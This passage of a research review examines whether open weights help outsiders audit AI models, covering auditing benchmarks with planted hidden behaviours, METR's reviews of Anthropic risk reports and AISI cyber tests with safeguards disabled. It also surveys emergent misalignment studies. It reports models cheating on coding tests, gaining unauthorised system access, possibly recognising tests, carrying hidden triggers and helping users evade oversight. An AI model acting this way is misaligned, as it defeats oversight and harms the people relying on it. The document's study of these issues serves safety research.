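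The black-box tools' lead also depends partly on how the models were trained. Text completion suits models that learned from plain documents because it prompts them in the format of their training. On models that learned from demonstrations, its success rate with a helper works out to only about 31%. When those models also had the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

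An outsider may not be able to use the best tools on a closed model. Chat APIs usually put every request into a conversation format, which rules out plain text completion and makes it hard to have the model write the user's part. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can choose the format. Some of the methods that *AuditBench* classifies as black-box may therefore be much easier to use on an open-weight model.

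Each group has only 14 models, so a single behaviour can move the averages. In the first group, the auditor found the planted scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with chat and an activation oracle. That one behaviour added almost 6 points to the tool's average for the group. None of the white-box tools helped with the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, but the auditor found it through user sampling with a helper in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. When these models wrote the user's part, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor followed this up.

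### Clues that the auditor missed

Some white-box tools produced good evidence that the auditor failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which pointed almost directly to the cheating, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead.

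The auditor also neglected black-box evidence, never using text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it had that tool without a helper. The success rates therefore reflect the auditor's skill as well as the tools' potential, and the tools might rank differently with a stronger AI or an experienced person as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the output of some white-box tools several times before an AI auditor could use it, which suggests that these tools could be improved.

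Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave a compact trace in its activations, while a flaw from ordinary training might be spread more widely. This should have favoured the white-box tools, so their weak results are stronger evidence against them.

The scoring doesn't count false alarms. The auditor lost nothing for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right, but in a real audit somebody would have to check all ten.

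Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the finding suits a company that keeps its weights private. But the team released the models, the auditor and the training data, so others can repeat the comparison with better tools.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., August 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that had arisen naturally. The researchers' system ran tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 answers to each. An AI investigator picked out unexpected behaviour and made various edits to the prompt to find the cause.

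For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short piece of code that generates random numbers. When the investigator changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 answers, so the names had caused the error. In a more worrying case, a model helped an employee secretly get around safety review and legal oversight, and the investigator traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

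The researchers then turned these results into a prediction test. Another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials it saw only the conversation, while in others it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a third tool that describes activations in words.

None of the three tools improved its predictions about either main model, Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The team also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The weak auditor in *AuditBench* therefore probably doesn't fully explain that paper's results. Karvonen also led the development of activation oracles, so the team had no obvious reason to want them to fail.

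The tools improved some predictions, but these gains were offset by cases in which the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. When an edit did change the behaviour, the output of the tool that describes activations in words included the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

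This test is narrower than an audit. The predictor could read the model's activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. That excluded steering and similar methods, which are among the main reasons to want white-box access. The study also used only behaviours that an AI had already noticed in the model's answers, so it didn't test whether the tools help find behaviour that seldom appears in answers.

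The investigator found thousands of explanations by editing prompts, at about $1 to $2 per investigation. Outsiders could do much of this through an API. But the comparison with white-box tools required access to the models' internals, so it used open-weight models, as *AuditBench* did. Open weights let people measure how useful white-box methods are, even if the methods turn out to be less useful than hoped.

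### Audits of small medical models

The evidence from medicine concerns much smaller systems. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with brain haemorrhages. They planted a relationship in most of the networks, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a certain level. GPT-6 Astra then used a tool for running calculations to examine each network. It identified the planted relationship in all 27 runs where it had the weights and in all 12 where it could see only the network's predictions.

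Perfect scores in both conditions mean the task was too easy to reveal any advantage from the weights. The experiment did show that weights are little use to an auditor who can't compute with them. When GPT-6 Astra had the weights in its prompt but no calculation tool, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights. The largest network in the study had 38,401 weights, and Llama 3.3 70B has nearly two million times that number.

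The second study, Liu and Yang's *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), used records of 19,435 stroke patients. The researchers trained eight models to predict patients' outcomes and made three flawed copies of each. One flaw made the model underestimate the risk for a group of patients. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so it seemed to protect patients. The third added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times using only queries, without knowing which were flawed.

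GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three failures were all on the same model, which had the smallest reversal. A script the researchers wrote for these kinds of flaws found all 24, so the task did not require a powerful AI. The prompt also listed the three types of problem to report, a hint that auditors of a new model would not have.

Many of its other reports were of little use. Of the 1,089 the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but very small, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra reported more problems on average in clean models (17.3) than in flawed ones (10.0). The planted flaw was first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but a user who didn't know whether a model was flawed would still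 have to check the list. Curl's maintainers had the same problem when AI reports began to arrive.

The study's white-box condition had only six runs, on two neural networks. GPT-6 Astra wrote a simplified version of each network, and the researchers measured how closely the simplified version's predictions matched the original's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The scores were 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Neither network had a planted flaw, so the scores provide almost no evidence about whether weights help auditors find flaws.

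There is also good reason to expect a different result for language models. The stroke models had 25 inputs, most of them yes-or-no questions, so an auditor can test a large share of the combinations that matter, which is impossible with the range of conversations a language model can have. The size of the input space was one of Casper and colleagues' main arguments, and it is hardly a problem for small medical models.

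### What remains of the 2024 argument

Casper and colleagues expected interpretability tools to help auditors. The new evidence weakens that part of their case, since current tools have given AI auditors modest help on some models and none on others. The evidence fits better with *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which argued that AI suits black-box audits because auditors can easily ask a system the same question repeatedly.

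But none of these experiments tested gradient-guided attacks or fine-tuning, the other white-box methods that Casper and colleagues recommended. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe two earlier results that favour deeper access. In one game, black-box access was not enough for human teams to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. In another study, an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than it could by prompting. That method needs the weights of both versions, which outsiders often have for open-weight models.

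Casper and colleagues also argued that auditors should disclose their methods and the access they had. The case for this is now stronger, because audits of the same 56 models succeeded 22% of the time with one tool and 58% with another. An auditor's failure to find a problem therefore means little unless readers know how the auditor searched.

### Special access without a release

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with the models' unedited reasoning and other non-public information. Most of METR's reviews of Anthropic, however, concerned what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box information.

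In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it considered several of the supporting arguments weak and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It also worried that the model might have recognised when it was being tested in some cases, which would make good results less reassuring. METR's confidence rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that required no special access.

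In August, Anthropic published another risk report, raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought "low" was probably right. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

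For this review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The larger problem was that the reviewers could examine only what Anthropic had written down and could not search for problems it had missed.

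Anthropic has since given METR much more access. In October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

METR had also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, whereas outside evaluators often get only days. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

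In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

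Private documents also contained information that no one could have learned from model weights. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

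The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which kinds of evidence were missing, but outsiders can't fully check its reasoning.

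This is a serious weakness in a field without settled methods. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are rarely precise enough to verify and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Experts may disagree about what the evidence means, and a private review lets only a few of them examine it. Anyone can check research on open-weight models, but it may not apply to the most capable systems.

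Preparing for an outside review can expose problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. The models had reached the internet because someone had set up the tests incorrectly, which could be learned only from the company's records.

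### Tests with the safeguards off

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of special access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested them without the cybersecurity safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. The institute asked the models to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

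GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity risk.

An outsider with the public version might have learned only that the model refuses such requests, which shows how well the safeguards work but not what the model can do without them. To measure that, the institute needed OpenAI to turn the safeguards off, but it did not need to inspect the weights. Anyone with enough hardware could run the same sort of test on an open-weight model of similar ability, because they could remove the safeguards themselves.

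No security team was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The results therefore don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company. They also don't show that members of the public could get the same help from the released versions, and outsiders who have only those versions can't repeat the test. The institute expects to test other developers' leading models.

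## Whether results can be repeated and carry over to the strongest models

Outsiders need special access to repeat AISI's tests. Research on a closed model that anyone can use also can't be repeated once the developer retires the model. Dong and colleagues, who recorded which models language researchers had used, also checked what had since happened to the closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

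Of the 20,575 papers that used these companies' closed models, 71.6% used at least one version that its developer had deprecated (marked for retirement) by June 2026, and 34.3% used at least one that had already shut down. The number of papers that had used a deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026.

Most of these papers had lost only some of their models, while 1,348 (6.6%) had lost every closed model they used. Just 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, and more than a quarter were too vague to match to any dated release, often because they read only "ChatGPT". Dong and colleagues therefore consider their figures lower bounds.

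Once a model is retired, researchers without its weights can't rerun experiments on it, but they can still test the conclusions on other models. For example, if one team finds that language models tend to flatter their users, another team can look for flattery in a newer model. If the second team finds none, it can't tell whether the first result was wrong or the models differ. With downloaded weights, it could rerun the original experiment to find out.

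### Why studies fail to repeat

Model retirement is only one of the obstacles to repeating results. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 85 studies from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were usable. The team partly reproduced two of the five and failed to reproduce the other three. Dong and colleagues cite this work as showing that nobody could fully reproduce any of 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models, but the team attempted far fewer.

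In the full set of 85, 35 studies had published no code or data, and another 15 had published too little to recover the rest. Eight did not even name the model. For the 18 that looked promising, the team listed every obstacle it met:

| Obstacle | Studies affected (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Missing files or scripts | 6 |
| Conflicting or unstated versions of other software | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
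| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not run at all | 2 |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
| A retired outside service other than the model | 1 |

Retired models were the only obstacle specific to commercial language models, and the only one that open weights would have removed. The conferences had awarded some of the studies a badge for reusable materials, but a year later about half of those studies no longer met its requirements.

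Some results that failed to repeat were far from the original figures. One study reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages, but Angermeir and colleagues got between about 46% and 55% in 15 new runs. The original paper did not specify the version of GPT-4, so the difference might come from the model or from something else in the set-up.

Chance also affects whether results can be repeated. In one of the two partly reproduced studies, the model's precision at finding vulnerabilities (the share of its warnings that were right) ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs of the same test, a range wide enough to include almost any published figure. Open-weight models can also give varying answers, but researchers who run them can control the settings and repeat the test as often as their hardware allows.

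Angermeir and colleagues did not try to reproduce a matching group of studies that used only open-weight models, so their work shows that research on closed models is often hard to repeat, but not how much easier open weights would make it. Most of the studies could not be reproduced because they lacked usable code or data, so the improvement might be fairly small unless researchers also share more of their materials.

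### What kind of claim needs open weights

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* sets out which conclusions each kind of model can support:

| Aim of the research | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something | Enough | Enough |
| Produce answers that people can check, such as proofs | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
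| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the product around it | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if the developer also supplies more than the output text | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

The conditions in the middle column correspond to three problems. First, developers change their models, sometimes without an announcement. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. Second, a closed product may contain hidden instructions, filters or a web search, so a researcher who sees a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model. Third, an outsider usually sees only the text of an answer, while a researcher with the weights could also calculate the probability the model gave to a second diagnosis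 that did not appear in the answer.

Under the framework, closed models in their present form are generally unsuitable for evaluation and comparison. Many safety findings are less affected because they belong in the table's first row. If a jailbreak makes a chatbot give working instructions for a weapon, one success is enough to show the danger, and the finding remains true after the company retires the model. The framework also allows that people who study harms from AI products should usually study the products people use. A claim that one company's model is safer than another's, or that a model has become safer since last year, needs much more evidence.

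Researchers who have a model's weights but not its training data often can't tell whether the model saw their test questions during training, so a good score on a well-known safety test could partly reflect memorized answers. Those who do have the data can draw firmer conclusions about its effects if they train the same model several times with different random starting points. But the model families that come with their data, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, are much weaker than the leading closed models, so a researcher may have to choose between a model they can fully explain and one whose behaviour matters more.

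### A discovery made through an API

Emergent misalignment is a good case for seeing how well findings carry over between models, because many teams have studied it. It occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, reported it in February 2025.

"Emergent Misalignment" fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model, through OpenAI's API on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and no warning about them. Besides writing insecure code, the resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and called for the eradication of humanity, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing of the kind.

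How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team got such answers 20% of the time on eight questions it had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions it had registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with 240 new prompts, each the start of a sentence for the model to complete. Misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on these prompts and by 23.1 points on a separate test of deception. The finding therefore held up when a second team tested the same model with different prompts. Outsiders will soon be unable to repeat the experiment on GPT-4o because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and retiring the model.

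### Repeating it on open models

The result carried over only partly to open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them, with up to 671 billion parameters, on the same kind of insecure code. They trained each model twice and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did so once.

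Larger models tended to become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment (1 would be perfect), although the few models above 200 billion parameters largely accounted for it. This is a serious problem for research on small models, because the typical open-weight model in published language research has about 8 billion parameters. A team that tried the original experiment only on models of that size would probably have found nothing. Schreiber and Goldstein, who saw no consistent emergent misalignment in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, point out that an earlier study of how harmful fine-tuning changes a model's internals used only models of that size.

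When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned, and the correlation with model size rose to 0.90. Some of this is less surprising because their prompts covered harm and human welfare, which are much closer to bad medical advice than to insecure code.

Other teams looked for data that would produce the effect in small models, so that more people could study it. One got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion parameters, and those answers were almost always coherent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical, financial and sports data, respectively, using prompts about other subjects. Researchers could therefore use modest hardware to study an effect first seen in a large closed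 model, but only after changing the training data.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation to size at all. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with about 3,200 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. In their scores, 0 means that the training made a model no worse, and 1 means that it became as bad as possible:

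| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

These models all have 70 billion parameters or fewer, so the table doesn't contradict the claim that models above 200 billion are especially susceptible. It does suggest that size is a poor predictor of susceptibility below that level. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B scored about the same here. But an earlier study that Schreiber and Goldstein cite found misalignment rates of up to 9% in the smaller model and about 42% in the larger one after training on medical data. The teams used different data and tests, and Domingues and colleagues trained each model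 only once on each dataset, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

The choice of test can also decide whether a finding seems to carry over. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 0% of the time on the eight questions from the original study. The broader test found a clear increase in discrimination in the same models, with an average score of 0.18, which a team using only the eight questions would have missed.

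The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected. Developers may have made newer models more resistant, but the training method could also explain the Qwen result. To save computing power, the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and in Qwen3.8-27B these weights reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of the 64 layers. None of these studies fine-tuned the strongest closed models of late 2026. Outsiders can learn whether those models are susceptible only if a developer lets them fine-tune them.

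### Explanations from inside and outside OpenAI

In June 2025, about four months after the discovery of emergent misalignment, OpenAI published its own study of the cause, announced in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). The full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments that outsiders could not have done. The team examined GPT-4o's activations, trained a version of the model that had never had safety training, and caused emergent misalignment in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers.

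To find the cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad data, then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether the answers became worse. The most important of these features was normally active on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

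The team's explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many characters, including nasty ones. Training it to give bad answers strengthens the nasty characters, because they are the sort who would give them. The model then behaves like them on other subjects too.

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and behavioural tests still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once bad data made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. This is a better result for white-box tools than those in *AuditBench*, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was fairly easy. They already knew what bad behaviour to look for, had prompts that reliably produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

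OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at features that had become less active. One seemed to represent the model's usual role as an assistant. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned version that the researcher tested, without making the answers incoherent.

Outside researchers can't check these results on GPT-4o, but they can look for the same mechanism in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for it in four open-weight models. Misaligned training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been behaving well.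 This is good evidence that OpenAI's explanation applies to models other than GPT-4o.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents from an open collection of training text for passages that activated the important features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Proving that these stories created the features would require training a model without the stories. The search is still a step towards finding the cause, and it required open data as well as weights.

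Another explanation has carried over less well. Outside researchers found a single direction in a model's activations that seemed to control misalignment, and removing it reduced one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. They found very similar directions in models trained on different bad data, which suggested a common mechanism. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that all those models were fine-tuned from one released checkpoint. The directions might have been similar because the models had the same starting point.

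*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) then reported a case in which the direction did not transfer. In a copy of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in that same copy reduced misalignment, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code increased it.

Popular open-weight models make it easy to mistake repeated studies of one model for independent confirmations. Ten studies of the same Llama or Qwen model count as only one confirmation if the finding depends on something peculiar to that model. Researchers can avoid this mistake by testing models from several developers, as Vetter's team did, and open weights make such testing cheap for small models.

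### Fixes that only seemed to work

OpenAI's study also found that further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers that training on insecure code had caused. Schreiber and Goldstein proposed stopping training before misalignment appears. They saved copies of their open-weight models during training and found that the models had learned an average of 93% of the intended skill by that point.

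They wrote that OpenAI's API did not give them such copies of GPT-4o, so they made each training step much smaller instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the model's performance on the task. Work on open-weight models had given them good reason to think gentler training would help, and a version of it then worked on a closed model. Early stopping is not fully reliable, though. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one. The early-stopped copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than a model trained on secure code.

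Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that other fixes can also hide misalignment. Using OpenAI's API, they trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%.

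The trigger could be a harmless topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user wrote that they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on 10,000 examples of good conversation did not fully solve the problem either, because models that had learned from insecure code could still give misaligned answers to prompts with a hint of code. OpenAI used secure code and correct health advice instead of general conversation, so this result doesn't show that its fix failed. But OpenAI tested its fix with questions that had no such hints, and those questions would have missed the misalignment found here.

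Dubiński and colleagues also corrected part of the original discovery. Betley's first study found no emergent misalignment when users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The new study found a significant amount in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts also mentioned education. The team repeated its mixed-data experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1 and saw the same effect, so this finding carried over from closed models to a large open-weight one. People will therefore be able to continue the work after OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, if they can afford to train a model of that size.

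### Whether developers use the findings

OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment is a response to outside work. Wang and colleagues tested their models on 44 of the original team's prompts and credit earlier research on steering with guiding their method. Some of that research used open-weight models, including a paper they cite that developed a way to steer Meta's Llama 2. So methods from open-weight research helped a developer study a closed model, although this doesn't show that OpenAI changed a product as a result.

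The clearest sign of a change in practice comes from Anthropic, which has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. In this technique, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts saying that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, for instance that the model may cheat on a coding task. The model is then less likely to learn to behave badly in general. In one outside study, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 20% to about 3%.

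That study used GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model, so it isn't evidence for the value of open weights. It also isn't clear how much Anthropic learned from outsiders, because its own researchers published on the technique in the same year. Dubiński and colleagues later found that inoculation can leave a trigger behind. Models misbehaved when a prompt resembled the added instruction, and sometimes even when it said the opposite. The problem was smaller, but did not disappear, in tests closer to Anthropic's way of training. Anthropic could use that result to improve its tests, but it also came mainly from a closed model's fine-tuning API.

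It is hard to find a public case of a developer changing a released closed model because of a particular finding made on an open-weight model, but this is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. A developer that fixes a flaw quietly has little reason to say where it learned of the flaw, and a general method may pass through several papers before a company uses it. Developers could make this much easier to judge by listing in their system cards which outside findings led them to change a model, safeguard or test, and which models researchers had studied to reach those findings.
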